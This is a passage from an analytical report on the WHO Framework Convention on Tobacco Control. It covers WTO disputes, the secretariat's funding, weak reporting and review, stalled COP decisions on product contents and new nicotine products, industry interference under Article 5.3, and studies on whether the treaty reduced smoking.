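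The World Trade Organization (WTO) examined Australia's packaging law after complaints from Honduras, the Dominican Republic, Cuba and Indonesia. WTO law presumes that a technical rule creates no unnecessary obstacle to trade if it serves a legitimate aim and follows a relevant international standard. Australia argued that the treaty's guidelines on packaging and advertising were such a standard. The WTO panel disagreed in 2018, but ruled for Australia based on evidence that the law helped reduce smoking. It also cited the guidelines when it found the limits on trademarks justified. In 2020, the WTO's Appellate Body upheld the ruling and described the panel's references to the guidelines as additional factual support.

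An earlier WTO case shows that guidelines can help a country that is outside the convention. Indonesia challenged an American ban on clove cigarettes. McInerney (2018), in *The WHO FCTC and global governance*, notes that the panel relied on the partial guidelines for Articles 9 and 10, although neither country had ratified the convention. The guidelines helped the United States show that banning flavours could reduce youth smoking. The United States still lost, because it had banned clove cigarettes, which came mostly from Indonesia, but not menthol cigarettes, which were mostly made domestically.

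### The secretariat and its money

The secretariat works from WHO's headquarters in Geneva, but McInerney points out that WHO has no legal authority over the convention and that the COP is independent of the World Health Assembly. The staff prepare COP sessions, support working groups, collect national reports and advise governments. The COP approves the secretariat's budget every two years. The money comes from compulsory dues, called assessed contributions, and from voluntary donations.

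Some parties do not pay. Those in arrears cannot chair a working group or sit on the Bureau, the small group of elected officials that runs the COP's business between sessions. This is a weak penalty for a government with little interest in either post.

Far more money for tobacco control has come from private foundations. McInerney puts funding from Bloomberg Philanthropies and the Gates Foundation at about one billion US dollars, and he considers it essential to the convention's success. Bloomberg also helped pay for Uruguay's defence against Philip Morris.

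This money has influenced which parts of the treaty get attention. Bloomberg funds MPOWER, a WHO programme that promotes six measures, including taxes, packet warnings and smoke-free laws. According to McInerney, this focus worried some parties and the secretariat. The six measures are probably good value, but they leave out lawsuits against the industry and alternatives for tobacco farmers, which the convention also covers.

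The secretariat has its own programme for poorer states, FCTC 2030, which began in 2017 with British funding in 15 countries. It helps governments draft laws, estimate what tobacco costs their economies and get ministries other than health to cooperate. Countries have to be selected for the programme, and the convention gives poorer parties no right to a particular amount of help.

### Reporting without inspection

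Parties normally report every two years through a common questionnaire, and the secretariat combines their answers in a global progress report. The officials who answer often work for the ministry responsible for the policy, and nobody visits the country to check what they report. Even honest officials may wrongly assume that people obey a law because it has been passed.

In 2024 the COP approved a revised questionnaire and a new online system. Article 5.2(b) requires each party to take measures against nicotine addiction as well as smoking. But the WHO FCTC's *Implementation of measures to prevent and reduce tobacco consumption, nicotine addiction* (2025) reports that the COP had never specifically considered how parties were carrying out the part on nicotine addiction, and that the revised questionnaire still has no questions about it.

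The COP also considered an "Implementation Review Mechanism", under which other parties would examine a country's record. Delegates made it voluntary and renamed it a peer review and support mechanism. The Council of the European Union's *WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control (FCTC)* (2024) records that 25 parties were interested in a trial with only 12 places. By November 2025, too few had volunteered for the trial to start, according to the Council's note on the COP session that month.

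The convention therefore has no inspectors, no committee that can find a party in breach and no penalties for breaking its rules. Campaign groups do some of the checking by publishing their own counts of national laws. These groups can embarrass a government that cares about its reputation in public health, but embarrassment is a weak threat to one that earns a lot from cigarettes.

### How the ozone treaty tightens its controls

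The Montreal Protocol gives its parties a stronger way to make rules between treaties. Through the adjustment procedure, they can change how much countries must cut their production and use of each listed chemical, and by when.

A party's proposal has to reach the others at least six months before they meet. If they cannot reach consensus, the parties can adopt the proposal by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others voting. The new figures normally bind every party, even those that voted against them, six months after the official notice goes out. No government needs to ratify the change, because each accepted the procedure when it joined.

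The parties soon used this power on CFCs. In 1990 they decided to eliminate CFCs by 2000 instead of halving their use, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996 for industrialised countries. They acted by consensus, but a government thinking of blocking the change knew the others could outvote it.

An adjustment works only for chemicals already on the list. To control hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs but warm the climate, the parties had to adopt an amendment in Kigali in 2016. It took effect in 2019 and binds only the countries that ratify it.

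With a similar procedure, the tobacco COP could raise the minimum size of health warnings from 30 to 50 per cent for all 183 parties. At present this would take an amendment, which would bind only the parties that accepted it. The guidelines have achieved part of this without adding any new duty. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids counted at least 110 countries and jurisdictions with picture warnings covering half of the packet or more.

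The adjustment procedure would be less useful for the rest of the convention, because it adjusts numbers and few of the articles contain any. Governments that refused to let the treaty set their taxes would hardly have let a later meeting do it by a two-thirds vote. The procedure also would not settle what to do about e-cigarettes, because they are a new product, like the HFCs.

### Seven years without progress on contents

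Work on the guidelines for Articles 9 and 10, which cover what goes into tobacco products and what companies must disclose, began at the same session as work on those for Article 8. The guidelines for Articles 9 and 10 are still unfinished. The WHO FCTC's *Regulation of contents and disclosure of tobacco products* (2025), a report by the Bureau, sets out the history.

The COP adopted partial guidelines in 2010 and added to them in 2012 and 2016. It had also asked for drafts on addictiveness and toxicity, which are harder subjects because governments need laboratories and good evidence before they can set limits. The working group produced no report for the 2018 session, and the COP suspended it. An expert group then studied why so few parties were carrying out the two articles. It found that many did not understand the requirements or lacked staff and money, and that legal problems and industry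 interference also held them back.

At the 2024 session in Panama, the parties disagreed about who should finish the work. Some wanted a new expert group to gather evidence first, while others wanted to bring back the old working group to complete the text. Stawiska (2024) reported in *WHO FCTC Conference of Parties Adopts New Decision* that delegates had agreed to create a working group, but according to the Bureau's later account, they reached no consensus. The choice probably mattered beyond procedure, because a working group would draft rules while an expert group could spend years on the evidence.

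For the November 2025 session, the Bureau proposed leaving the question for a later one and helping parties use the existing guidelines. The European Union supported this but worried that the work "would be postponed indefinitely", in the words of a Council of the European Union paper on the EU's positions. The parties could not agree even on this proposal, and the work was postponed without a decision. The official list of the session's 14 decisions, the WHO FCTC's *Decisions* (2025), has none on Articles 9 and 10.

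### E-cigarettes and nicotine pouches

The convention defines tobacco products as those made wholly or partly from tobacco leaf. Heated tobacco products, which warm tobacco without burning it, fit that definition, and the COP confirmed in 2018 that the convention applies to them. E-cigarettes heat a liquid, and nicotine pouches go under the lip. Most of these products contain nicotine but no leaf, so many of the convention's articles do not clearly cover them. Countries that want stricter rules therefore rely on Article 5.2(b), because its duty to address nicotine addiction does not depend on leaf.

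In 2014 and 2016, the COP invited parties to stop unproven health claims about e-cigarettes and to consider banning or otherwise regulating them. Nearly any national policy fits this wording. Brazil, India and Thailand ban the sale of e-cigarettes, while the United Kingdom has given them to smokers free of charge.

Such different policies reflect a disagreement about who uses the products. Supporters of harm reduction want smokers who cannot give up nicotine to get it in a less dangerous form. They can cite a review by Cochrane, a network that assesses medical research, which found strong evidence that e-cigarettes with nicotine help more people quit smoking than patches or gum. They also point out that the convention's own definition of tobacco control includes "harm reduction strategies". Opponents worry about teenagers who would never have smoked, and they distrust health claims from companies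 that lied about cigarettes for decades. Both sides may be right about different users, so a country with many adult smokers and good enforcement could reasonably choose a different policy from one with few smokers and many young people.

In Panama in 2024, the parties took no separate decision on e-cigarettes or heated tobacco. According to Stawiska, Guatemala led a group, including the Philippines, China, Russia, and Antigua and Barbuda, that presented the new products as less risky than cigarettes and wanted more debate and research. Saint Kitts and Nevis proposed a working group on harm reduction, according to Tobacco Tactics' *Interference around COP 11 & MOP 4*, from a British research group that monitors the industry.

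At the parties' session in Geneva in November 2025, Brazil, the Maldives, Panama and Thailand proposed a draft encouraging parties to do more to prevent nicotine addiction. Saint Kitts and Nevis offered a rival draft closer to the industry's view, according to Sassmannshausen (2025), in *'Unprecedented Levels of Industry Interference' Stalls Decisions on New Tobacco Products*. The committee did not take up the subject until Friday, the day before the session ended. After what the secretariat's acting head, Andrew Black, called "many, many hours of debate", the parties postponed the matter until their 2027 session in Yerevan.

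It is harder to establish who blocked agreement. The daily journals record when the parties failed to reach consensus but not which countries objected, so the names come from journalists and campaigners, who mostly favour strict rules. The National Committee Against Smoking mentions tobacco-growing countries in southern Africa and states in the Balkans, the Caribbean and Central Asia. It also says that Italy, Greece, Slovakia, the Czech Republic, Romania and Bulgaria tried to weaken the European Union's position before the session.

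The table shows what the two sessions did on the main subjects.

| Subject | Panama, February 2024 | Geneva, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-border advertising | New guidelines | No new decision |
| Measures beyond the convention | Expert group | Invitation to consider its 16 options |
| Liability | Expert group | Invitation to consider its options |
| Environment | Call to act on waste and consider rules on filters | Invitation to consider wider rules; no ban on filters |
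| Contents and disclosure | No agreement | No agreement |
| New nicotine products | No separate decision | Two rival drafts, no agreement |
| Review of national records | Voluntary peer review | Too few volunteers |

The parties agreed most easily on texts that left the choice to each government. The 16 options for going beyond the convention include bans on selling tobacco to anyone born after a certain year, which are far more radical than anything in Brazil's draft. But the expert group offered the options as voluntary, so a government that disliked them could let the decision pass. Even so, the European Union was too divided to support or oppose the decision.

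Consensus also favors governments content with the status quo. A country that opposes new rules on pouches only has to keep objecting until the session ends, which delays a decision for another two years. Companies can use that time to build a market, and a government may find pouches harder to ban once many of its voters use them. The convention still allows parties to act alone in the meantime. The delay most hurts countries that wanted an agreed international text to cite, as Uruguay did, when a company challenges their law.

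## Keeping the tobacco industry out of policymaking

Tobacco companies often gain when governments delay new rules, and the convention's negotiators expected them to lobby for delay. Article 5.3 therefore requires each party to protect its tobacco control policies from the "commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry", in accordance with national law. According to *What can tobacco control teach us about vested interests in food* (Zhou, Jones and colleagues, 2025), no other treaty contains specific duties of this kind. At climate conferences, by contrast, fossil fuel companies together have more people than any national delegation.

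### What the companies' documents showed

In the 1990s, lawsuits in the United States forced the large cigarette companies to release millions of internal documents. WHO appointed a committee of experts to search them for evidence that the industry had worked against WHO. In 2001 the World Health Assembly cited the committee's finding that the industry had spent years trying to undermine efforts by governments and WHO to combat tobacco use.

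By 1997 the tobacco industry was already planning how to influence the future convention, according to Tobacco Tactics' *Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*. Philip Morris hired a consultancy, Mongoven, Biscoe & Duchin, to write two papers on it. The consultants thought it unrealistic to stop the treaty but advised that the company could influence its wording. They also explored setting up non-governmental organisations to counter the health campaigners. According to *Impact of implementation of the WHO FCTC on the tobacco industry's behaviour*, companies later offered voluntary rules as an alternative to the treaty and persuaded a few governments to intervene for them.

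The documents explain why the treaty contains Article 5.3, but Gregory Jacob, a lawyer on the American delegation from 2001 to 2003 who later criticized how the parties use the article, recalls that the negotiators spent little time on it. The chairman's draft said that parties "shall avoid harmful interference by the tobacco industry". Jacob (2018) recounts in *Administering the Mark of Cain* that many delegations found this too strong, especially those whose constitutions let all lawful interests take part in policymaking. The final text dropped the phrase and added the reference to national law.

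Jacob considers the final version softer. It does give governments more room to follow their own laws, but it drops the word "harmful", so a government need not show that lobbying has done damage before it acts.

### What the guidelines ask officials to do

The COP unanimously adopted guidelines on Article 5.3 in Durban in November 2008. They start from the principle that there is a "fundamental and irreconcilable conflict" between the industry's interests and public health. In the text WHO published, they apply to every branch and level of government, and cover tobacco companies and the people and organisations that work to further the industry's interests.

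Suppose a health ministry wants to require a tracking code on every cigarette packet and needs to know how fast a factory's machines can print one. The guidelines allow contact that is "strictly necessary" for regulation, so officials can meet the manufacturer. They should limit the discussion to what they need to know, hold the meeting in public if possible, and otherwise publish a record of it. They should refuse any draft regulation the company has written, any voluntary code it offers in place of the law, and any help with a campaign against smoking in schools.

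Officials who work on tobacco policy should declare any past job in the industry and sell any shares they hold in it. If they plan to join a tobacco company within a set period after leaving office, they should tell their institution. Nobody employed by the industry should sit on a committee that sets tobacco policy or on a delegation to the COP. Governments should also ban the industry's political donations or at least make the recipients disclose them.

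The guidelines recommend requiring tobacco companies to report their production, revenue, marketing and lobbying, with penalties for false information. A government can therefore obtain much of what the industry knows without treating it as a partner. The guidelines also advise against tax breaks for tobacco companies. They describe the companies' charitable projects as a form of marketing and advise governments not to accept them.

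Governments should treat state-owned tobacco companies the same as private ones. Officials who manage these companies should not set tobacco policy, and company representatives should not serve on COP delegations.

The guidelines only encourage parties to follow them "to the extent possible", and courts have not treated them as binding. In 2014 a Dutch anti-smoking foundation sued its government over contacts with tobacco companies, including a private meeting with the finance minister. The court found no breach of the convention. An Indian court likewise held that the guidelines did not stop a government from taking part in a conference sponsored by the industry. Publicity from the Dutch case still helped persuade the government to restrict its contact with tobacco companies. Jacob, who thinks the courts were right, cites this as an example of campaigners turning recommendations into practical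 obligations.

### Measuring what governments do

By 2025, 102 countries had reported at least one measure in line with the guidelines, according to *Implementing the World Health Organization* (Bhojani, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). But a single circular to health officials is enough for a country to be counted. Campaigners at the Global Center for Good Governance in Tobacco Control (GGTC) in Bangkok compile the most detailed comparison of countries, the Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index. They do this as part of STOP, a network that monitors the industry with money from Bloomberg Philanthropies.

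The Global Tobacco Index (2025) is based on 20 questions under headings such as policy development, unnecessary contact and conflicts of interest. Campaign groups in each country answer the questions using public information and score each answer up to 5, so the worst possible total is 100. The 2025 edition covers 100 countries and the two years to March 2025.

Brunei had the best score, 14, followed by Palau with 30 and Botswana with 33. The Dominican Republic had the worst, 98, and ranked just below Switzerland and the United States. Scores worsened in 46 of the 90 countries also covered in the 2023 edition and improved in 34, according to STOP's *Government Efforts to Protect Policy from Tobacco Industry Interference Deteriorate* (2025).

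In 22 countries, senior officials went to work for tobacco companies or tobacco executives took senior government posts. Philip Morris paid for politicians to visit its sites in Switzerland and Italy. After one such trip, a Brazilian senator introduced a bill to lift Brazil's ban on e-cigarettes. The trip may not have changed the senator's mind, since companies tend to invite politicians who already sympathise with them, but the guidelines advise against accepting such trips in either case.

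The three countries with the worst scores have not joined the convention, so Article 5.3 does not bind them. The five non-parties in the Index have an average score of about 90, compared with 59 for the 95 parties. Membership may have helped, but governments close to the industry were also less likely to join.

Because the Index depends on public information, a government may look better than it is if it publishes little and the country has few independent journalists. Iran came seventh, although its state is involved in making tobacco. The *2025 Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index* (Assunta and Dela Rosa, 2025) attributes the differences between countries to political will, but some could come from how much each country's campaigners were able to find out.

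The Index also measures how governments deal with companies, not how many people smoke. New Zealand fell from 2nd place to 53rd after a new government reversed several tobacco laws. According to Metro News, New Zealand minister Casey Costello called the Index "ridiculous" and said smoking rates were what mattered. Smoking rates are the better measure of whether a country's whole tobacco policy works, but they can fall for many reasons and are weak evidence of who influenced the policy.

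### Why the rules stop at the health ministry

*One Industry, Shared Playbooks, Uneven Defenses*, published in March 2026 on a website for the convention's specialist advice centres, helps explain the poor scores. It draws on six interviews with tobacco control advocates from different regions and concludes that Article 5.3 is weakest where only the health ministry applies it. In Thailand and Iran, awareness of the article drops once a decision moves to the finance or trade ministry. Peru made faster progress after it wrote the article into law as a duty of the whole government. In the Netherlands, ministries have formal rules on contact with the industry, but members of parliament still dispute how far the article applies to them.

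Six advocates are a small and one-sided sample, but larger studies that include officials support the main finding. *Norms, rules and policy tools* (Ralston, Hirpa and colleagues, 2022) drew on 115 interviews in Ethiopia, India and Uganda. Officials outside health mostly accepted that the industry's interests conflicted with public health, but did not conclude that they should avoid the industry. A trade official in Uganda acknowledged the conflict and added, "you have to support the economy." An Ethiopian customs official argued that "talking to someone is not interference". All three countries had rules limiting contact, but only India had official guidance on which meetings counted as necessary.

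The study by Bhojani and colleagues covered 17 Indian states that had adopted their own policies on Article 5.3, and drew on discussion groups with 258 people. In nine states, hardly anyone outside the health department knew the policy existed. One state sent its order to all its district magistrates, but only five magistrates passed it on to other departments. Fewer than half the states had an oversight committee that had ever met. Participants nevertheless thought visible interference had declined, and some agencies had used the policy as a reason to refuse the industry's money.

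### Lobbying around the November 2025 COP

The WHO FCTC secretariat warned governments on 22 October 2025 that the industry was trying to place sympathetic people in national delegations and was funding groups that posed as independent. Tobacco Tactics, whose researchers at the University of Bath belong to the STOP network, recorded several examples. In one, the Honduran foreign ministry invited companies, including British American Tobacco (BAT) and Philip Morris, to a meeting to coordinate the country's position at the COP, and asked them for written contributions. The ministry announced this on a government website, so the meeting was fairly transparent, but it is hard to see why regulation made it "strictly necessary".

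Two of the 23 members of the Philippine delegation were from the agriculture department and had been senior officials of the National Tobacco Administration, a government agency, according to *'Tobacco industry-friendly' officials dominate PH delegation to Geneva conference* (Cruz, 2025), published by the Philippine news site VERA Files. The headline overstates the evidence, because the article gives specific grounds for concern about only three members, and the health department had more people in the delegation than any other ministry.

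A group of Brazilian politicians and tobacco organisations travelled to Geneva but could not enter the sessions. They instead met several times with Brazil's ambassador to the UN there. Brazil still co-sponsored the stricter of the two drafts on nicotine addiction, so access to a government's diplomats did not guarantee influence over its position.

Gan Quan of Vital Strategies, the health organisation where STOP's director works, told Sassmannshausen that the make-up of the delegations was "a bit out of control". He and other campaigners blame the industry for the lack of agreement on new products. Lobbying probably contributed, but tobacco-growing countries also have farmers, jobs and tax revenue to protect, so their governments might have taken the same position anyway.

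### The case that the article is read too broadly

Tobacco companies say that they accept Article 5.3 but object to how officials apply it. In 2009 BAT's chief executive, Paul Adams, called the guidelines a potential recipe to "vilify and marginalise" legitimate businesses that pay taxes and employ thousands of people, and warned that they could drive the trade underground. Philip Morris says that it "respects and supports" the article but that a "misreading" of it also shuts out people with no link to the industry. *Article 5.3* (Bialous, 2025) quotes both companies. According to the Center for Public Integrity, a Philip Morris spokeswoman told journalists in 2010 that the guidelines "do not prohibit" governments from involving companies in lawmaking. This is true, since the guidelines are voluntary, but they advise against any involvement that regulation does not require.

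Jacob, whose article had support from the Reason Foundation, an American free-market think tank, makes the fullest case against the present practice. He points out that the COP twice refused observer status to Interpol, which works against smuggling, and says the only reason was that Interpol had cooperated with tobacco companies on tracking shipments. In 2014 the COP also turned down the World Farmers' Organisation while discussing how to help tobacco growers find other crops. Jacob argues that policymakers lose useful information when they exclude everyone with an economic interest.

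Harm-reduction advocates complain that the COP leaves out people who use e-cigarettes and similar products. According to GSTHR's *Tobacco harm reduction and the FCTC* (2025), the COP had given observer status to only 28 non-governmental organisations, compared with 3,782 at the climate convention, and none of the 28 represented these users. GSTHR also objects that the 2025 agenda prejudged a scientific question by calling harm reduction the industry's "narrative". GSTHR gets its money from Global Action to End Smoking, which Philip Morris funds, but says its donor had no say in the paper.

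Defenders of the article reply that companies can still answer public consultations, supply data that regulators request and challenge laws in court. Article 5.3 also limits whom governments work with but not which evidence they may read, so a health ministry can study independent trials of e-cigarettes without meeting anyone who sells them. Companies' past conduct gives governments a reason to be careful with evidence that is not independent. According to Zhou and colleagues, the High Court of England and Wales cited the article in 2016 as part of the evidence of the industry's duplicity.

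This reply is convincing when applied to the companies and the groups they pay. Even the Interpol decision is easier to defend than Jacob suggests, because Philip Morris had pledged 15 million euros to Interpol in 2012. But the guidelines also cover anyone who works "to further the interests" of the industry, and officials could apply that phrase to people who merely agree with a company, such as a former smoker who has never received industry money but wants e-cigarettes to stay legal. Officials can check a group's funding, but if they judge it by its opinions, they may exclude independent critics along with the industry's allies.

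Under the COP's original rules, sessions were public by default, but the parties began closing most of them because so many industry representatives were attending as members of the public. An Australian delegate noted in 2014 that this had also kept out academics and students. The COP could broadcast its committee sessions without letting companies attend, although some delegates fear that the industry would use the recordings to pressure them at home.

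Zhou and colleagues do not think the same rule would suit every industry. Governments need to work with food companies on issues such as food safety, and some of those companies could start selling healthier products. The case for excluding an industry is therefore strongest where its main product is harmful and regulators do not need its help. Both conditions are relevant to any proposal for a similar rule for AI companies.

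### Governments that own tobacco companies

A government that owns a tobacco company cannot keep the industry at a distance as other governments can, because its budget benefits from cigarette sales. GSTHR points out that the parties exclude private companies from the COP while governments with tobacco businesses take part. China's state company sells 46 per cent of the world's cigarettes, and the Japanese government owns 37.5 per cent of Japan Tobacco. Thailand, Vietnam, Egypt and Iran also have large state holdings. GSTHR's complaint is partly justified, but the parties cannot exclude China from a treaty it has joined.

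Before the 2016 COP, the secretariat proposed the narrower solution of refusing credentials to delegates with ties to state tobacco companies. Several governments objected that Article 5.3 does not mention excluding delegates and that each state chooses its own representatives, and the parties postponed the matter.

Where the state owns a tobacco company, the guidelines recommend separating the officials who run it from those who make health policy. This is difficult in China, where one organisation both regulates the tobacco trade and runs the state company. Even after separation, the finance ministry still has a reason to oppose measures that reduce sales. State ownership does not always lead to a poor score in the Index. Japan scored 86 and China 73, but Thailand scored 50, better than the average party.

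Selling a state-owned tobacco company would end the government's share of the profits, though it would still collect tobacco taxes. The Ethiopian state owned the country's only cigarette maker until 2016, and its interest in the business helped delay parliament's approval of the convention for more than a decade, according to *Tobacco control and prevention efforts in Ethiopia pre- and post-ratification*. In 2019, as the company was passing to Japan Tobacco International, Ethiopia put several of the guidelines into law. Its regulator has since used that law to close a meeting hall the company sponsored. But the buyer belongs to Japan Tobacco, so the Japanese government now has a stake in Ethiopian cigarette sales. Assunta and Dela Rosa report that Japanese embassies in at least seven other countries have helped promote the company's business.

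## Whether the tobacco convention reduced smoking

Tobacco use has become less common since the convention took effect. UN Geneva (2025) puts the share of adults who use tobacco at 26.2 per cent in 2010 and 19.5 per cent in 2024. But cigarette consumption per adult had been falling since about 1985, long before governments began to negotiate, so the decline alone does not show that the treaty helped.

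The convention reduced smoking only if governments adopted its measures, the measures work, and some governments would have done less without the treaty. Researchers have good evidence on adoption and on whether the measures work, but they disagree about what the treaty added, largely because nearly every country joined it.

### Tobacco use in 2024

WHO wanted to cut the share of people using tobacco by 30 per cent between 2010 and 2025, and PAHO's *WHO tobacco trends report* (2025) puts the reduction so far at 27 per cent. The number of users fell much less, by about 120 million, or 9 per cent, because the population grew. About 1.2 billion people still use tobacco, and more than four in five of them are men. Women met the 30 per cent target in 2020, but WHO does not expect men to reach it until 2031.

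More than half of the global decline was in WHO's South-East Asia region, where the share of men using tobacco fell from 70 per cent in 2000 to 37 per cent in 2024. In the Western Pacific, which includes China, use among all adults fell only from 25.8 per cent in 2010 to 22.9 per cent. Africa has the lowest rate, 9.5 per cent, but its number of users is still rising as its population grows. Europe now has the highest rate, 24.1 per cent. *Placing smoking prevalence in the context of tobacco control measures in Europe* (2025) cites a forecast that use there will fall by only 17 per cent, against a target of 30 per cent.

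These figures leave out e-cigarettes. WHO's first global estimate is that more than 100 million people use them, including at least 15 million children aged 13 to 15. Some of the adults have presumably switched from cigarettes, so part of the fall in tobacco use may be a change of product.

### Which measures governments adopted

WHO grades national tobacco laws. *Implementation of key demand-reduction measures of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* (Gravely, Giovino and colleagues, 2017) uses those grades to count how many of 126 countries had reached the top level on five measures.

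| Measure | What the top grade requires | Countries in 2007 | Countries in 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes (Article 6) | At least 75 per cent of the retail price | 3 | 28 |
| Smoke (Article 8) | All public places completely smoke-free | 7 | 35 |
| Warnings (Article 11) | Pictures and text on half of the packet | 7 | 32 |
| Advertising (Article 13) | A ban on all direct and indirect forms | 4 | 16 |
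| Help with quitting (Article 14) | A free national telephone line and subsidised treatment | 10 | 20 |

The number of countries at the top grade rose for every measure but stayed low. In 2014, 51 of the 126 countries had no measure at the top grade, and only one had all five. Most of these countries may still have been complying with the treaty, because the top grade requires more than the treaty does, especially on warnings and taxes. The low figure for advertising is harder to excuse, because most parties had passed their five-year deadline by 2014.

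Coverage has grown since. WHO (2025) counted 6.1 billion people covered by at least one measure from its MPOWER package at best-practice level. Four countries had every measure at that level, seven were one measure short, and 40 had none.

Parties to the treaty adopted more top-grade measures on average than countries outside it. Gravely and colleagues found that the 116 parties in their sample had an average of 0.3 such measures in 2007 and 1.1 in 2014. The average for the ten other countries, which included the United States, Indonesia and Switzerland, rose from 0 to 0.4. But ten countries are too few for a firm conclusion, and the researchers acknowledge that some governments may have stayed out because they already cared less about tobacco control.

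Hiilamo and Glantz (2021), in *Global Implementation of Tobacco Demand Reduction Measures Specified in Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*, addressed part of this problem by looking at how long countries had been parties. After allowing for each country's income, government capacity and laws before ratification, they found that countries that had been parties longer were more likely to have smoking bans and picture warnings by 2018 or 2019. The earliest members may have been keener on tobacco control, but this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because except on taxes, a country's policies before ratification did not predict which ones it adopted later.

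Gravely and colleagues report that an expert group assessing the convention's impact concluded that it had increased the adoption of strong measures. *Impact assessment of the WHO FCTC over its first decade* describes the group's methods. The convention's secretariat drew up 14 open-ended questions for WHO's tobacco advisers in six regions, and the group also used reports from country visits and an early version of Gravely's statistics. For the same assessment, *Impact of the WHO FCTC over the first decade* (Chung-Hall, Craig and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 128 studies and rated progress on 17 of the treaty's articles.

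Interviews and visits can reveal what statistics miss, such as whether a health minister used the treaty to win an argument in cabinet. But the advisers worked on tobacco control, and the treaty's secretariat wrote their questions. The assessment is therefore better evidence of how the treaty could help than of how much it did.

### Whether the measures reduce smoking

Gravely and colleagues also tested whether smoking fell further in countries that adopted more measures. For each country, they compared the increase in the number of top-grade measures from 2007 to 2014 with the change in the share of people aged 15 or over who smoked from 2005 to 2015. The average smoking rate across all the countries fell from 24.7 to 22.2 per cent. Each extra measure was associated with a fall of 1.57 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval (roughly, the range of values compatible with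 the data) from 0.63 to 2.51.

When the researchers adjusted for region, income and treaty membership, the fall per measure shrank to 0.94 points, with an interval from 0.13 to 1.76. As a percentage of each country's starting rate, the adjusted fall was 3.2 per cent, but the interval ran from a fall of 6.8 per cent to a rise of 0.4 per cent, so it did not rule out zero.

The link between tobacco laws and falling smoking rates does not establish that the laws caused the fall. Smoking bans are easier to pass where smoking is already becoming less popular, so the law and the decline may have a common cause. WHO's smoking rates also come from a statistical model that combines surveys of uneven quality. However, the grades are based on the text of the law and not on its enforcement, which probably makes the measures look less effective than they are when obeyed.

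Other research supports the main finding. Flor, Reitsma and colleagues (2021), in *The effects of tobacco control policies on global smoking prevalence*, found that smoking bans, warnings, advertising bans and taxes each reduce smoking, and reduce it more when combined. They estimated that there would have been about 100 million fewer smokers if 155 countries had adopted the strictest smoking bans, warnings and advertising bans in 2009 and raised cigarette prices to at least 7.73 international dollars, a unit that adjusts for differences in the cost of living.

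But the same law can have different effects in different places. *Tobacco control policies in the 21st century* cites a study of countries that already had fairly strong policies, where each extra point on a WHO policy score was associated with a fall of 0.39 to 0.50 percentage points in daily smoking. Countries that began with weak policies and high smoking rates struggled to reduce smoking even when their scores improved.

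Warnings and campaigns should also work by teaching people about the harm, but a 2026 study of smokers in 46 countries, 43 of them parties to the convention, found little sign of this. *Changes in knowledge of the major harms of tobacco smoking and secondhand smoke exposure* reports no overall change over two decades in how many smokers knew that smoking and second-hand smoke cause five diseases. This may understate what people learned, because smokers who took the warnings seriously and quit would no longer be surveyed.

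### Looking for a change in the trend

Even if the measures work, governments might have adopted them without a treaty. *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control on global cigarette consumption* (Hoffman, Poirier and colleagues, 2019) therefore looked for an effect of the treaty itself. It used national cigarette consumption figures from 1970 to 2015 for 71 countries, which account for over 95 per cent of the cigarettes smoked worldwide. Much of the existing public data was unsuitable for this test because it came from models, as *Cigarette consumption estimates for 71 countries from 1970 to 2015* points out. Models tend to smooth out the sudden changes that a before-and-after test depends on finding.

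One of their two methods was an interrupted time series, which extends the trend from before an event and checks whether later figures depart from it. They applied it to the yearly change in the number of cigarettes smoked per adult. Their estimates give this equation:

yearly change = 22.5 − 1.67 × (years since the early 1970s) + 24.1 (after 2003) + 1.73 × (years after 2003)

The first two terms describe the old trend. Consumption per adult was growing by about 22 cigarettes a year at the start, stopped growing in the mid-1980s and was falling by roughly 30 a year by 2003. If the treaty had sped up the decline, the last two terms would be negative. Both were positive, which would mean a slower decline, but neither differed significantly from zero. The 95 per cent intervals were −1 to 49 for the sudden change in 2003 and −3.2 to 6.7 for the gradual one.

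This was a demanding test for the treaty. Under the old trend, the yearly fall in consumption grew by 1.67 cigarettes every year, and the method assumes that this would have continued without the treaty, bringing the yearly fall to about 47 cigarettes in 2013. The intervals are also wide, so a sudden improvement would have been statistically significant only if the yearly fall had jumped by about 25 cigarettes, nearly doubling.

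For their other method, an event model, Hoffman and colleagues worked out how cigarette consumption before 2003 was related to a country's economy, political system, tobacco industry and level of development. They used these relationships, rather than extending a straight line, to predict consumption after 2003, then compared the predictions with actual consumption.

By 2008, actual consumption was 150 cigarettes per adult a year higher than predicted. Only a gap of more than 364 cigarettes, about one a day for every adult in the world, including non-smokers, would have fallen outside the 95 per cent range. The analysis could therefore have missed a smaller effect in either direction.

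They repeated the analysis, measuring change from 1999, when the talks began, and from the year the treaty became binding in each country. They ran 42 further checks and still found no significant change in the global trend.

The global figure hid large differences between countries. By 2013, adults in high-income countries were smoking over 1,000 fewer cigarettes a year than the event model predicted, while adults in low- and middle-income countries were smoking over 500 more. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that companies may have moved their marketing to countries with weaker rules. If so, the treaty could have done unintended harm there.

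Factors other than the treaty may also explain these trends. Countries joining the European Union had to adopt strict tobacco rules, and rising incomes made cigarettes more affordable in poorer countries. The evidence for a benefit in rich countries is also less consistent than it first appears, because the time series showed a faster decline in smoking in Europe but no significant change in high-income countries as a group.

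Some supporters of the convention accepted the result and blamed poor implementation. A commentary published by Inter Press Service called the study an "urgent call to action" and urged more effort in low- and middle-income countries. Poor implementation could well explain why measures that work had no visible effect worldwide, but it is only a partial defence of the treaty, because the treaty's purpose was to get governments to implement those measures.

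### A study with the opposite result

Paraje, Flores Muñoz and colleagues (2024), in *Reductions in smoking due to ratification of the Framework Convention for Tobacco Control*, disputed Hoffman's finding. They objected to using 2003 as the main starting point, because only five countries ratified that year, and to relying on a trend that went back to 1970. The first objection is weaker than it sounds because Hoffman and colleagues also tested the date each country became bound by the treaty.

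Paraje and colleagues compared the ten years before and the ten years after each of 170 countries ratified the convention. They studied smoking among people aged 10 to 24, because most lifelong smokers start by 25, and quitting among people aged 45 to 59.

Ten years after ratification, the rate of smoking in the younger group was 7.5 per cent lower than the earlier trend implied, with an interval from 4.5 to 10.6. The researchers estimated that this meant 24 million fewer young smokers, but the interval is very wide, from 0.4 million to 47.6 million. They also estimated that 2 million more people in the older group had quit.

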